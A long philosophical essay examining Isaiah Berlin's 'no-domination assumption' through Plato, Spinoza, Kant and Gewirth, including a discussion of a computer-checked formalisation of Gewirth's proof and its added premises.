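# Would a fully rational society be free of domination?

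## What the assumption says and the distinctions needed to test it

A long line of political philosophers has traced oppression to defective reasoning. On this view, perfectly rational people would live together without masters, because either nobody would want to dominate others or anyone who did would fail. In his 1958 inaugural lecture as Chichele Professor of Social and Political Theory at Oxford, the British philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1909–97) identified this view as a premise shared by thinkers who agreed on little else. The lecture remains among the most influential texts in its field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*. Berlin's no-domination assumption is that in a society of perfectly rational beings the lust for domination would be "absent or ineffective".

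Berlin set out the view to question it. He was a liberal and an opponent of Soviet Communism. He was also a value pluralist, which means he thought that there are several genuine values and that they can conflict with no single correct ranking.

The assumption belongs to Isaiah Berlin's discussion of freedom. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he summarized what he saw as the word's two central senses. Freedom in the negative sense is the room that other people leave a person to live his own life. Freedom in the positive sense is self-government, where the source of authority lies in the person or in his own community. Domination becomes a problem for the positive sense when there is more than one person. If you and I are each free when we follow our own rational wills, our wills may conflict.

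In "The Temple of Sarastro", a section of *Two Concepts of Liberty* named after the priest-ruler in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*, Berlin (1969) reconstructed the rationalist argument that a fully rational society would be free of domination. The argument assumes that what is right for me must, for the same reasons, be right for any other rational person, and that every genuine question about how to live together has exactly one true answer. Since two truths cannot contradict each other, there must be a just order in which the correct answer to my claim never conflicts with the correct answer to yours. Any rational person could discover this order and would accept it. Fully rational people would respect the reason in one another and have no wish to fight or to rule. Existing societies still need coercion to stop the strong and unscrupulous from oppressing the weak, but only because their members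 are not yet rational. On this view, the wish to oppress is a symptom of irrationality, which rational methods can explain and cure. Berlin credited Spinoza, Hegel and Marx each with a different explanation and cure, and added that not all such theories can be combined.

This rests on an idea that Berlin called the "metaphysical heart of rationalism", that understanding why something must be as it is means willing it to be so. On this view, a rational citizen would not feel a rational law as an obstacle, just as a mathematician does not feel the rules of arithmetic as one. Nor would such a citizen feel thwarted by another person's rational plan, and someone whom nobody thwarts has no motive to impose his will on others.

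At the end of the section Berlin restated the position as four assumptions:

1. All people have one true purpose and only one, rational self-direction.
2. The ends of all rational beings fit together in one harmonious pattern, though some people may see it more clearly than others.
3. All conflict comes from a clash between reason and what is irrational or not yet fully rational. Such clashes are avoidable in principle, and between wholly rational beings they cannot happen.
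4. People who have become rational will obey the laws of their own natures, which are the same in everyone, and will therefore be completely law-abiding and completely free.

The no-domination assumption is nearly a special case of the claim about conflict, because people fight for domination and also use it as a means of fighting. The claim that all rational ends harmonise is meant to support the assumption, because if your ends and mine fit together, neither of us gains by overriding the other. The claim about obedience extends the assumption from motives to institutions, since people who obey the law of their own accord need nobody to enforce it.

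Berlin ended by asking whether any of the four assumptions is demonstrable, "or, perhaps, even true". A good answer would not fully settle whether a rational society would be free of domination, because a person can deny that all rational ends form a single pattern and still think that rational people would live with their differences without trying to master one another. Berlin also thought that the four assumptions had historically led to rule by the supposedly wise, but that is an objection to how the doctrine was used, and the doctrine could still be true.

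### "Absent" and "ineffective"

According to the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, Berlin tended to convey his thought by accumulation and repetition rather than by explicit logical steps, and readers have interpreted the same passages of the lecture very differently. For example, just before his formula about domination, he has the rationalists claim that rational people "lack all desire" to dominate. The formula itself is weaker, because it allows that the desire might remain but have no effect.

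These are different claims, and the weaker one can be true in more than one way. A licensing officer who enjoys making applicants grovel may notice the impulse, judge that nothing counts in favour of it, and process the form. Or he may give in to it, and an appeals office may reverse every abusive decision within the day. In both cases the desire is ineffective. But the appeals office would restrain an unreasonable officer just as well, so its success shows very little about what reason does to desire. Good institutions therefore don't support the formula unless its defenders can also show that rational people would build such institutions and keep them working.

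Berlin described rationalists as believing that any craving for oppression is the first sign that people have not yet found the true solution to the problems of social life. If every such craving counts as proof of insufficient reason, no observed tyrant can count against the assumption. The assumption can be tested only if one can tell whether a person is rational without first looking at whether he wants to dominate others.

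### Domination, and wanting it

Domination is one agent's standing power to interfere with another at will, whether or not the agent ever uses it. A slaveholder who is too kind or too lazy to give orders still dominates the people he owns.

The idle slaveholder is a standard example among the neorepublicans, a school of political theorists around Philip Pettit who treat domination as the chief political evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) records a dispute over whether power that nobody exercises should count. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would reserve the word for actual or attempted interference, partly because nearly everyone is strong enough to harm somebody. The entry nevertheless reports broad agreement that a person can be dominated while nobody is actively interfering with him. The choice of definition matters for Berlin's formula. A change in people's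 motives might be enough to end domination if it were only the use of power, but if it is the holding of power, then the distribution of power or the checks on it must change, whatever the holder's motives.

A desire to dominate, meaning a wish for power over other agents, can be intrinsic or instrumental. It is intrinsic when a person wants power for its own sake, as the licensing officer does, and instrumental when the person wants it as a means to something else, such as safety or a reliable income. Berlin's word "lust" suggests the intrinsic kind, though lacking "all desire" to dominate would mean lacking both. An intrinsic desire goes away only if the person changes, but an instrumental one can quickly disappear when circumstances change and return when they change again, even if the person's character and intelligence stay the same.

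### Three theses in one formula

With these terms in hand, the no-domination assumption divides into three theses, which its defenders and critics have often run together.

The desire thesis is that rational agents do not want power over others. Anna, a hypothetical farmer, lives in a valley with a single spring. She takes no pleasure in giving orders and would be just as content if every household had its own well. She has no intrinsic desire for power over others, and in that respect she fits the thesis.

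The reason thesis is that rational agents have no reason to seek such power, not even an instrumental one. Anna is a counterexample. In a dry summer, her neighbours may draw the spring down before her crop is ready, and the crop would be safe if she could close the sluice whenever she liked. She therefore has an instrumental reason to want control over her neighbours' water, even though she doesn't care about control for its own sake.

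The outcome thesis is that a society of rational agents would contain no domination. Suppose that Anna's daughter inherits the spring and an unlimited legal right to close it. She has her own well, never wanted the right, gains nothing from it and has never used it. Her neighbours can still water their fields only as long as she allows it. Real cases are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination notes that a man who rejects patriarchy may still hold unjust power over women because of what his society enables him to do.

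The desire thesis therefore entails neither of the others. Anna's case shows that an agent can have a reason to seek power without intrinsically desiring it, and her daughter's case shows that domination can exist where nobody desires it. Strengthening the thesis to say that rational agents have neither an intrinsic nor an instrumental desire for power would still not rule out their having a reason to seek it. Anna may have such a reason but no desire because she hasn't noticed what the sluice could do for her. Or she may have noticed, but judged that the quarrel with the neighbours would do her more harm than the water would do her good, so that other reasons outweigh her reason to seek power. The strengthened thesis would also not rule out the daughter's domination of her neighbours, because their position never depended on what she wanted.

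The outcome thesis does not entail the desire thesis either. If every household in a valley longs to control the spring, but a water court with honest bailiffs stops them all, the outcome thesis may hold even though the desire thesis is plainly false. This is the "ineffective" half of Berlin's formula, because the court keeps the households' desire for control from having any effect.

### Two conceptions of rationality

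Whether any of the three theses is plausible depends on what "rational" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Isaiah Berlin* lists several senses in which Berlin used "rationalism" without distinguishing them. One is the ethical view that freedom or goodness consists in conforming to rational laws. Another is the psychological view that rational considerations do or could supply people's main motives. The no-domination assumption needs both, because the irrationality of domination would not prevent it unless people acted on rational considerations. Berlin rejected every form of rationalism on the list, but he also distanced himself from anti-rationalism and may have counted himself among the "troubled rationalists".

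Instrumental rationality is choosing the best means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), almost everyone accepts it as part of practical rationality, which concerns what to do, and some philosophers have argued that there is nothing more to practical rationality. Substantive rationality also includes having the ends that reason is said to require.

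The same encyclopedia entry illustrates the difference with a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. He knows that pressing a certain button will start one, and he intends to press it, so his attitudes are fully coherent. He ought to press the button according to theories that derive an agent's reasons from his desires, but presumably not according to theories that derive them from what is independently valuable. The desire thesis, read instrumentally, fails because a coherent agent can also have mastery over other people as an end and pursue it with great skill. Way (2012) similarly concludes in *Rationality, instrumental* that if instrumental rationality is all there is to practical rationality, it is not always rational to be moral.

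The thinkers Berlin described clearly had the substantive conception in mind, since they spoke of one true purpose. The desire thesis could be true on that conception, but it becomes empty if "rational" is defined to include not wishing to dominate. The thesis would then mean only that tyrants do not meet the definition. A serious argument has to start from something the tyrant already accepts or cannot avoid, such as his wish for his own good or his view of himself as an agent, and show that domination conflicts with it.

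The reason thesis faces a different obstacle, which arises on both conceptions. Philosophers commonly hold that reasons pass from ends to means: if there is reason to secure the harvest, and controlling the spring would secure it, there is some reason to control the spring. The inference holds even when reason requires the end itself, as it plausibly does with staying alive. A defender of the thesis has to block this inference somewhere, and a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality suggests how. Suppose that improving a college's policy requires killing the one old don who vetoes every change. Some people deny that the value of the improvement gives anyone any reason to kill him, and a rationalist could say the same about dominating one's neighbours. The usual reply is that the reason exists, and that mentioning it sounds odd only because other reasons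 so heavily outweigh it.

If that reply is right, the defensible version of the thesis is the more modest claim that rational agents never have *sufficient* reason to seek domination. A defender has to show this case by case, or from some general fact about what a person loses by seeking it. The logic of means and ends gives the modest version some support. An agent can coherently refuse one sufficient means to her end if another will do, so Anna can decline the sluice without being irrational if a water-sharing contract would protect her crop equally well. Much then depends on whether such contracts are available and whether people keep them.

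### Knowing that others are rational

Berlin wrote of a society of perfectly rational beings without saying what they know about one another. Each might be rational while suspecting that the rest are not. A stronger possibility is common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the idea with a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who has. Once a student announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

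Common knowledge of rationality removes the fear that the other party is a fool or a fanatic, but it does not guarantee a good result, as an example from David Hume shows. Two farmers, Alan and Fiona, each need the other's help to harvest their corn, and Alan's ripens first. If Fiona helps Alan, he will have nothing further to gain from her, so he will not help her when her corn ripens. In the encyclopedia's version of the game, this outcome is Alan's best, worth 4 to him, and Fiona's worst, worth 0 to her. Fiona foresees it and does not help Alan. He does not help her either, and a good part of both crops rots, though both would have done better by helping each other.

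Neither farmer reasons badly, and Fiona is not mistaken about anything. She needs to know only that Alan is rational and understands the situation, and further layers of knowledge would just confirm her decision to stay home. The story counts against the claim that bad outcomes between people come only from deficient reason, at least where reason means instrumental reason. It does not directly refute the no-domination assumption, because nobody in it dominates anybody.

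A believer in substantive rationality will object that Alan is not fully rational. If he has promised to help, he still has a reason to keep his word after his own barn is full, and if Fiona knew he would act on that reason, she could safely help him first. Thomas Hobbes attributed the opposite view to a character he called the "Foole", who sees no reason to honour an agreement once the other side has performed its part. The objection therefore needs an argument that the Foole could not dismiss by pointing out that he is already getting everything he wants.

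## The argument that the highest good can be shared by everyone

One reply to the Foole is that he is mistaken about his own good. If one person can have the best thing in a human life without leaving less for others, someone who understands this has little to gain by dominating his neighbours. Plato gave an early version of this reply, and the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–77) turned it into a proof.

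### Plato's city of good men

In the first book of Plato's *Republic* (Benjamin Jowett's translation, Project Gutenberg), Thrasymachus argues that rulers look after their subjects as shepherds look after sheep, fattening them for their own or their masters' benefit. He thinks the happiest man is the tyrant, who takes the citizens' property and enslaves them. Socrates answers that every art serves something other than the person who practises it. Medicine produces health in the patient, and if the doctor earns a fee, he does so by a separate art of getting paid. Ruling likewise benefits the ruled, so nobody does it willingly without money, honour or a penalty for refusing. Good men care for neither money nor honour, but they fear the penalty, which is being ruled by someone worse. Socrates concludes that in a city of only good men, people would compete to avoid office as hard as they now compete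 to win it.

This supports the thesis that rational agents do not want power over others. A city of good men even removes the good man's one instrumental reason for taking office, since there are no bad candidates to keep out. But Socrates deals with the shepherd by definition, saying that a shepherd, strictly as a shepherd, cares only for the flock. That does not protect the sheep if the same man is also a butcher. Good men would not abuse the office because their good lies elsewhere, but at this point in the dialogue Socrates has not explained where. Somebody would also still have to hold the office, and a reluctant ruler with unchecked powers dominates his subjects just as Anna's daughter dominates her neighbours.

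Socrates then adds an argument about expertise. A musician tuning a lyre does not try to outdo other musicians, only people who cannot tune one, whereas an ignorant person tries to outdo everybody. If the just man resembles the expert, he will not try to get more than other just men. The comparison is persuasive for tuning, because my getting a string right does not stop you from getting yours right, but it may not hold for everything that matters in life.

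### Spinoza's proof

Part IV of Spinoza's *Ethics* (Project Gutenberg edition, 1997) contains an argument that the highest good, at least, can be shared by everyone. It starts from the claim that reason requires each person to love himself, to seek what is really useful to him, and to preserve his own being as far as he can. Spinoza wrote that he hoped starting from self-interest would win the attention of readers who thought it the root of impiety. This starting point also suits an argument with a tyrant, because he already accepts it.

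The proof depends on a distinction between being passive and being active. A person is passive when something arises in him of which he is only a partial cause. Passive affects, or passions, are emotions of this sort, and their strength depends on the power of outside things compared with his own. A sailor's terror in a storm, for example, depends on the storm as well as on the sailor. A person is active when what he does follows from his own nature alone, which in Spinoza's view happens only in so far as he understands. Propositions 32 to 37 then go as follows:

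- **Proposition 32.** In so far as people are subject to passions, they do not agree in nature. Passions reflect a lack of power, and a shared lack is no real likeness. A man and a stone are not alike just because both are finite.
- **Proposition 33.** One object can affect two people differently, or the same person differently on different days. Passions therefore make people unlike each other and make each of them inconstant.
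- **Proposition 34.** People whom passions move in different ways can come to hate and injure one another.
- **Proposition 35.** In so far as people live by reason, they always agree. Each person wants what he judges to be good, and what reason judges to be good really is good. People guided by reason therefore do only what is good for human nature, and so for each human being.
- **Proposition 36.** Their highest good is common to all. When the mind reasons, what it seeks is to understand, and the greatest thing it can understand is God, whom Spinoza identified with Nature. Everyone can have this knowledge equally.
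- **Proposition 37.** Each of them therefore wants for other people the good that he wants for himself. A person who lives by reason is the most useful thing there is to other people, so each has grounds for wanting more such people. People also love a thing more steadily when they see others loving it.

In Part V Spinoza added that envy cannot taint the love of God, which grows as we think of more people sharing it. Ordinary learning is similar. A student who grasps a theorem does not use it up, and a second student who grasps it may explain it better or find a mistake. If everything people wanted were like this, they would have nothing to fight over.

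### Ambition

Spinoza also explained why people who are not rational try to control one another. In Part III of the *Ethics* (Project Gutenberg edition), he argued that we imitate the emotions of people we think are like us. We love something more steadfastly when others love it too, and we waver when they shun it. We therefore try to make others love what we love, an effort Spinoza called ambition. We each naturally want others to live according to our own disposition. Since everyone wants this, people get in one another's way, and although they all wish to be loved, they end up hating one another.

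Ambition in this sense becomes a desire to dominate only when others do not share the ambitious person's tastes. An ambitious man who loves hunting would be happy if his neighbours took it up of their own accord. If they prefer to stay at home, he starts to want power over them, because he wishes to see his own tastes confirmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Political Philosophy* (2008) traces both religious persecution and resistance to it back to this wish, since people are inclined to force their views on others and to resist when others do the same to them.

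In Spinoza's account, a man who lives by reason still wants others to live as he does. Spinoza held that this same appetite is ambition in a man governed by passion and a virtue, which he called piety, in a man governed by reason. Because the pious man lives by understanding, he wants others to understand too, and he tries to bring them to live by their own reason. Force is of little use for this, because threats can make someone attend a geometry lecture but cannot make them see why a proof works.

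This is a stronger defence of the no-domination assumption than Plato's reluctant rulers, because it explains what happens to the desire. The rational person still cares how others live, but what he wants is now something he cannot get by commanding them. The defence covers only desires that have changed in this way. A rational person still needs to eat, and he can get food by commanding people.

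### Peter and Paul

Spinoza saw that goods only one person can possess were a problem for his proof. In his example, Peter alone has something that Paul also loves. Paul hates him for it, Peter hates Paul in return, and each tries to injure the other. The two men seem to quarrel because they are alike, which would contradict the claim that people are good for one another insofar as they agree in nature. Spinoza replied that loving the same thing only strengthens each man's love. They hate each other because they differ, since Peter is glad to think of the thing as his and Paul is pained to think of it as lost.

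The reply describes the quarrel correctly, but the proof still fails. Paul's belief that he lacks the thing is true, so reasoning would not change it. If Paul had the thing instead, he would be glad and the other man would be pained. The two men differ in who has the thing but need not differ in their nature or understanding, and perfectly rational people can differ in the same way.

Part III suggests a better reply. Because people imitate one another's emotions, Paul may love the thing only because he sees Peter enjoying it. Spinoza pointed to small children, who want whatever they see delighting others. He also held that an emotion stops being a passion once a person forms a clear idea of it, so if Paul understood why he wanted Peter's horse, he might stop wanting it. This plausibly explains much envy, especially over luxuries and status, but it does not help with things that Paul would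 need even if he had never met Peter.

In his note to proposition 36, Spinoza considered whether people who live by reason would be at odds if the highest good were not common to all. He did not deny that they would, but he answered that the supposition is impossible, because the highest good follows from the essence of the human mind, and it belongs to that essence to know God. The harmony of rational people therefore depends on a particular theory of value, in which the mind, in so far as it reasons, judges nothing useful except what helps it to understand. A value pluralist such as Berlin would reject that theory. Someone who thinks that raising a child or leading an expedition is worthwhile in itself, not just as an aid to understanding, has goods that another person can take away.

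### One dose of medicine

The argument faces a further difficulty even if we accept Spinoza's theory of value, because people need some things they cannot share in order to enjoy a good that they can. Suppose that Clara and Hugo have the same fatal infection and there is only one dose of the cure. Half a dose would save neither of them. Both are fully rational in Spinoza's sense, know this about each other, and care most about understanding. Spinoza held that the human body needs many other bodies to preserve it, and that the effort to preserve oneself is the first and only foundation of virtue. Clara and Hugo therefore each have the same reason to want the dose for themselves. Thomas Hobbes considered this kind of competition one of the main causes of quarrel.

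Spinoza could reply that each patient is more useful to the other alive than dead, since nothing is more useful to a human being than another who lives by reason. But Clara can benefit from Hugo's company only if she survives. Spinoza could also appeal to Part V, where he argued that something eternal in the human mind does not perish with the body. The patient who died would then lose less than they had feared, though Spinoza also held that memory and imagination last only as long as the body does. Peace between the patients would then depend on this doctrine as well as on their rationality.

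Spinoza's most promising answer is that a free man, meaning one whom reason alone guides, never deceives anyone, even to escape death. If Clara and Hugo agreed to draw lots, the loser would not steal the dose. Spinoza argued that if reason advised one person to break faith, it would advise everyone to do so, and people would then have reason not to have common laws, which he thought absurd. This argument is about consistency, and its strength doesn't depend on whether any good is common to all. It is also in tension with his view, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that a contract has force only as long as it is useful. It is hard to see what use the agreement still has for whoever loses the draw.

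Plato tried to remove such conflicts by changing what people own. In the annotated text of the *Republic* on Perseids, a platform for classical texts, the city's soldiers live in common quarters and have nothing private. Plato's best city is the one where most people say "mine" and "not mine" of the same things. A note to that passage compares it with Spinoza's wish that people seeking a common good could be like one mind and one body. But even if Clara and Hugo owned the dose in common, the question of which of them drinks it would remain, because they have separate bodies.

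So far neither of them wants power over the other. Suppose instead that the illness is chronic. In most months a courier brings two doses, but in some months only one, and whoever misses a dose spends the month in severe pain. The doses are kept in a locked cabinet. Whoever holds the key can always take the first dose and withhold any second dose, so the other patient depends on the holder's goodwill even in months when there is enough for both. Clara now has the same kind of reason to want the key as Anna had to want control of the sluice.

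Like Anna and her neighbours, Clara and Hugo could instead agree to take turns in the lean months, if each could rely on the other to keep the agreement. But Spinoza's proof that everyone can share in understanding doesn't show that they could rely on each other, because they have to divide medicine, not understanding.

### Whether a shared nature brings harmony

The difficulty comes from a step Spinoza took just before the propositions about reason. He argued that nothing can harm us through a quality it shares with us, because it would then be able to destroy that quality in itself, which is absurd. From this he inferred that whatever agrees with our nature is good for us. But the premise rules out only self-destruction, so a quality could still lead one individual to harm another who shares it. Hugo's drive to survive leads him to drink the dose and leave Clara to die, without destroying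 itself.

Both patients want to survive, but Clara wants Clara to survive and Hugo wants Hugo to survive, so their desires are the same only under a general description. Proposition 35 moves from what is good for human nature to what is good for each individual human being without accounting for this difference. Both patients will agree that medicine is good for human nature, but that does not settle which of them should have it.

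Spinoza might say that Clara and Hugo conflict in so far as they are finite bodies that depend on outside things, not *in so far as* they are rational. Nearly all his propositions contain a qualification of this kind, which makes them much easier to defend. But the qualified propositions describe only one aspect of a person, while the no-domination assumption is about whole persons living together. Spinoza himself held that human beings are always part of nature and therefore always subject to passions. He called the hypothesis that people might be born free, and so have only adequate ideas, "false and inconceivable", except when we look solely at human nature in the abstract. If finitude alone can set rational people at odds, the rationalists in Berlin's reconstruction were wrong to believe that conflict always comes from a failure of reason.

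Spinoza also could not appeal to a right not to be dominated, because his political writings equate natural right with power. In his view, big fish eat small ones by the right of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it would follow that Cortés conquered the Aztecs by right, but not that the conquest was good. For Spinoza, an action is good only if it increases someone's power to live and act. To show that a rational person would never dominate others, he therefore had to show that domination makes the dominator worse off than friendship would.

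Spinoza gave some grounds for thinking so. Two people of the same nature who join forces are twice as powerful as either alone, and harmony that rests on fear is insecure. According to the encyclopedia entry, he also argued that unchecked power leaves a king worse off, as well as everyone else. These are sensible generalisations about politics, but Spinoza noticed a large exception, which was that no state had lasted as long without notable change as the despotic empire of the Turks. He replied that a population too frightened to resist is not at peace, because peace is a harmony of minds. To persuade a sultan who cares more about staying in power than about harmony of minds, Spinoza would need a further argument, which would again be that understanding is the highest good.

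### Two limits that Spinoza accepted

Spinoza did not expect reason to keep the peace in any actual state. If people lived by reason, he wrote in his second note to proposition 37, everyone could keep his natural right without injuring his neighbour. But they rarely do, and knowing what is good does not by itself restrain an emotion. Only a stronger, contrary emotion can do that. People refrain from harming others because they fear a greater harm to themselves, so a society must take over the right to avenge injuries and back its laws with threats. Some people in such a society may still want to dominate others, but if the laws work, they will not succeed.

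According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, total agreement is possible only in so far as people are fully rational, and a state can reasonably aim only for the next-best level of agreement, by reducing fear and building trust. Spinoza's designs for doing this rely more on institutions, such as large councils and constitutional limits on kings, than on wisdom. Michael Rosenthal, whom the entry cites, suggests that Spinoza also gave religion a role in discouraging free riders, people who take the benefits of an agreement without keeping to it. If seeing that cooperation is useful were enough to make people cooperate, it would be hard to explain why anyone free rides.

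The other limit is that the harmony Spinoza proved holds only between beings of the same nature. In his first note to proposition 37, he dismissed the law against slaughtering animals as superstition. He did not deny that animals feel, but he thought that because their nature is unlike ours, reason does not tell us to associate with them as it tells us to associate with other people, and we may "use them as we please". He also held that humans' greater power gives them greater rights over animals. A fully rational person could therefore treat every other species as material for his own use without violating that harmony. Plato's comparison with the musicians has a similar gap, since the just man in it refuses to outdo those like him but is willing to outdo those unlike him. David Hume later raised a related question about creatures that are rational but much weaker than we are.

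Much also depends on which human beings count as having the same nature. Spinoza died before finishing his account of democracy, but the part he wrote excludes women and servants from political rights. He defended excluding women partly by claiming that they are naturally unequal to men.

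## The argument that a consistent agent must respect other agents

Spinoza's proof fails when rational people need something that they cannot all have. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) started instead from what acting for any reason involves. Both argued that anyone who acts has to regard his own agency as important, and cannot consistently do so while treating other people's agency as unimportant. If they were right, a tyrant contradicts himself no matter how scarce goods are or how much he gains from tyranny, and so does the Foole, even if he loses nothing by breaking his word.

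### Kant's formula of humanity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that one principle binds every rational being, whatever that being wants. He called it the categorical imperative and stated it in several ways. The one most relevant to domination is the formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". By humanity he meant, roughly, the capacity to choose ends and pursue them by reason.

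The formula allows some ways of using other people. If Anna pays a neighbour to dig a ditch, she uses him as a means, but he took the job for his own purposes and could have turned it down. Kant's example of wrongful use is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. The lender cannot agree to what the borrower is doing, because he would not lend if he knew. The borrower has in effect made the lender's decision for him, as a master does openly and every day to the people under him.

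Kant thought that treating another person as a mere tool was a failure of reason as well as of kindness. He argued that each rational being necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, and that his rationality entitles him to do so. The same reason applies to every other rational being, so someone who treats his own rational nature as an end and another person's as a tool is judging two identical cases differently. More kindness would not correct the mistake, since a kind slaveholder still lets his own purposes determine which purposes other people may have.

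Kant's kingdom of ends is a community of rational beings who all live by this principle. Its members together make the laws they are subject to, so it has no place for a master who lays down laws for people with no say in them. Berlin's rationalists had a similar society in mind, although members of Kant's kingdom may pursue different private ends within the common laws.

The argument assumes that I see myself as an end because of my rational nature. A tyrant might answer that he cares about his purposes because they are his, and that he does not care about rational nature as such. The British philosopher Bernard Williams explained in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that Kant thought of the moral agent as, in a sense, only a rational agent, a self outside time and causality and distinct from the particular person with a name and a history. Gewirth tried to reach a similar conclusion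 without this metaphysics.

### Gewirth's derivation

Gewirth's argument, which he first set out in full in *Reason and Morality* (1978), proceeds from the point of view of an agent, meaning anyone who acts voluntarily for purposes. It does not try to prove directly that people have rights. It tries to prove that every agent must accept that they do, or else contradict himself. In the first person, the steps are as follows:

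1. I act for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I value it enough to act for it. My standard of value need not be a moral one.
3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to pursue them. I must therefore regard these as necessary goods, and accept that I must have them.
4. I must claim a right to freedom and well-being. In other words, I must hold that all other people ought at least to refrain from removing them or interfering with them.
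5. The sufficient ground of my claim is that I am an agent with purposes I want to fulfil.
6. Every other agent meets this condition too, so I must grant every agent the same right.

Well-being here includes life, health and the food needed to sustain them. Gewirth called rights to such things generic because every kind of action depends on those things. His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires each agent to act in accord with the generic rights of the people he affects as well as his own.

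The argument depends most on its fourth step. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defended this step by supposing that I deny having the right. I must then also deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. So they may interfere, which means it is permissible for me not to have these things. But at the third step I accepted that I *must* have them, and Gewirth took these two judgments to contradict each other. He insisted that the "must" and the "may" rest on the same standard, my own needs as an agent, since otherwise there would be no contradiction.

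At the fourth step, the right is still what Gewirth called a prudential right, because the claimant's own needs justify it. It becomes a moral right when the claimant extends it to others. Martin Golding could not see what a prudential right might be, and thought that a self-interested person could speak of rights only after joining others in a cooperative undertaking. Gewirth answered that slaves have claimed rights against masters with whom they had no agreement.

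### A master who claims freedom for himself alone

Suppose that Conrad owns a quarry, works it with forced labour, and holds that he alone has a right to freedom. If he says he has this right because of his noble birth, he must accept that he would have no right to freedom if he had been born to labourers. But the first four steps apply to Conrad simply because he acts for purposes, so they would apply equally if he were a labourer. He would then have to both claim the right and deny it. Gewirth used this argument against every ground narrower than agency, including merit, race and profession.

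Conrad might say instead that he is a better agent than his labourers, more far-sighted and more disciplined. Gewirth agreed that such abilities vary, but he thought that having purposes one wants to fulfil does not come in degrees. His test for who has rights is more inclusive than Spinoza's in one respect, because it depends on agency and not on belonging to the same species. It still denies some people full rights, since Gewirth held that those who lack the abilities of a normal agent have the generic rights only in proportion to the abilities they do have.

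A third answer is "because I am Conrad". This is harder to dismiss, since Conrad cannot easily imagine not being Conrad, although any labourer in the quarry can also say who he is. Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book-length defence of Gewirth, discussed a similar answer in *Williams' False Dilemma*. He argued that an agent can think of himself as the particular agent he is only by thinking of himself as one of a class of beings who each value their own chosen purposes.

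Conrad's best option is to claim no right at all. He wants to be free and employs guards, but he makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. Gewirth needs the fourth step to show that a rational agent cannot take this position.

### The computer-checked proof

*Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2018) reconstructs the derivation in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from stated axioms by stated rules. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller undertook the work partly because another researcher had proposed Gewirth's principle as a safeguard for artificial general intelligence. They first proved that every agent must accept, from his own standpoint, that he has a claim right to his freedom and well-being. In April 2019 they added the stronger theorem that every agent must accept that *all* agents have this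 right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* that an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. They also used a search program to find a model in which all the axioms hold, which shows that the axioms do not contradict one another. The model contains two possible worlds and only one individual, so it provides little evidence about whether the axioms are plausible for a society.

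To make the argument valid, they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- Being an agent is an essential property of whatever has it. One consequence is that anyone who is an agent from his own standpoint is also an agent from everyone else's.
- If an agent must regard something as good simply because of what is involved in being an agent, and the thing is possible, then it ought to come about.
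- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. They called this "ought implies ought to can", a variation on Kant's principle that ought implies can.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not actually possible.

They also assumed that each agent's freedom and well-being are possible but not guaranteed.

The interference premise is too strong as stated. Because it is an "if and only if" claim, it implies that whenever a person cannot have freedom and well-being, somebody is interfering with them. This is false when an avalanche has buried a climber, since nobody is interfering with the climber.

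The premise about goodness matters more for Conrad. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller described the obligation in it as instrumental, and said it was the weakest premise they could find that would make the proof work. But in their formal language an obligation means only that something ought to be so, and doesn't belong to anyone. The premise therefore takes us from "Conrad must regard his freedom as good" to "Conrad's freedom ought to exist", and the remaining axioms turn this into a duty for everybody else. Conrad can accept that he must value his own freedom and still reject the premise. The proof shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows if we grant such a premise, but it gives Conrad no reason to grant it.

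### From needing freedom to having a right to it

Williams had objected to the same move in ordinary language. He agreed that every agent needs a basic freedom from interference, and that if agency alone gives me a right, it gives everyone the same right. But he thought the argument goes wrong when I first claim the right.

Suppose that Conrad demands, "Let nobody interfere with my freedom", and that a labourer called Tom demands the same for himself. Conrad must admit that Tom's demand is as reasonable as his own, but only in the sense that Tom, given his needs, is as rational in making his demand as Conrad is in making his. It does not follow that Conrad has a reason to comply. As Williams put it, Tom's reasons for doing something are not in themselves reasons for anybody else to do anything.

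Gewirth's defence of the fourth step seemed to leave Conrad with only two options, to forbid interference or to permit it. Williams asked why Conrad should make any rule at all. We can take a legal system's silence on something as permission, but where there is no law, silence neither permits nor forbids anything. Williams quoted the egoist Max Stirner on a man attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." Conrad can likewise say that his guards defend him, not a right of his.

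Gewirth had anticipated this objection and admitted that it would be conclusive if a self-interested agent could do without any notion of what ought to be done, but he argued that no agent can. If Conrad's office is on fire and he can survive only by running, he must accept that he ought to run. Gewirth inferred that Conrad must then accept that he ought to be free to run, that other people ought not to block the door, and finally that he has a right to his life.

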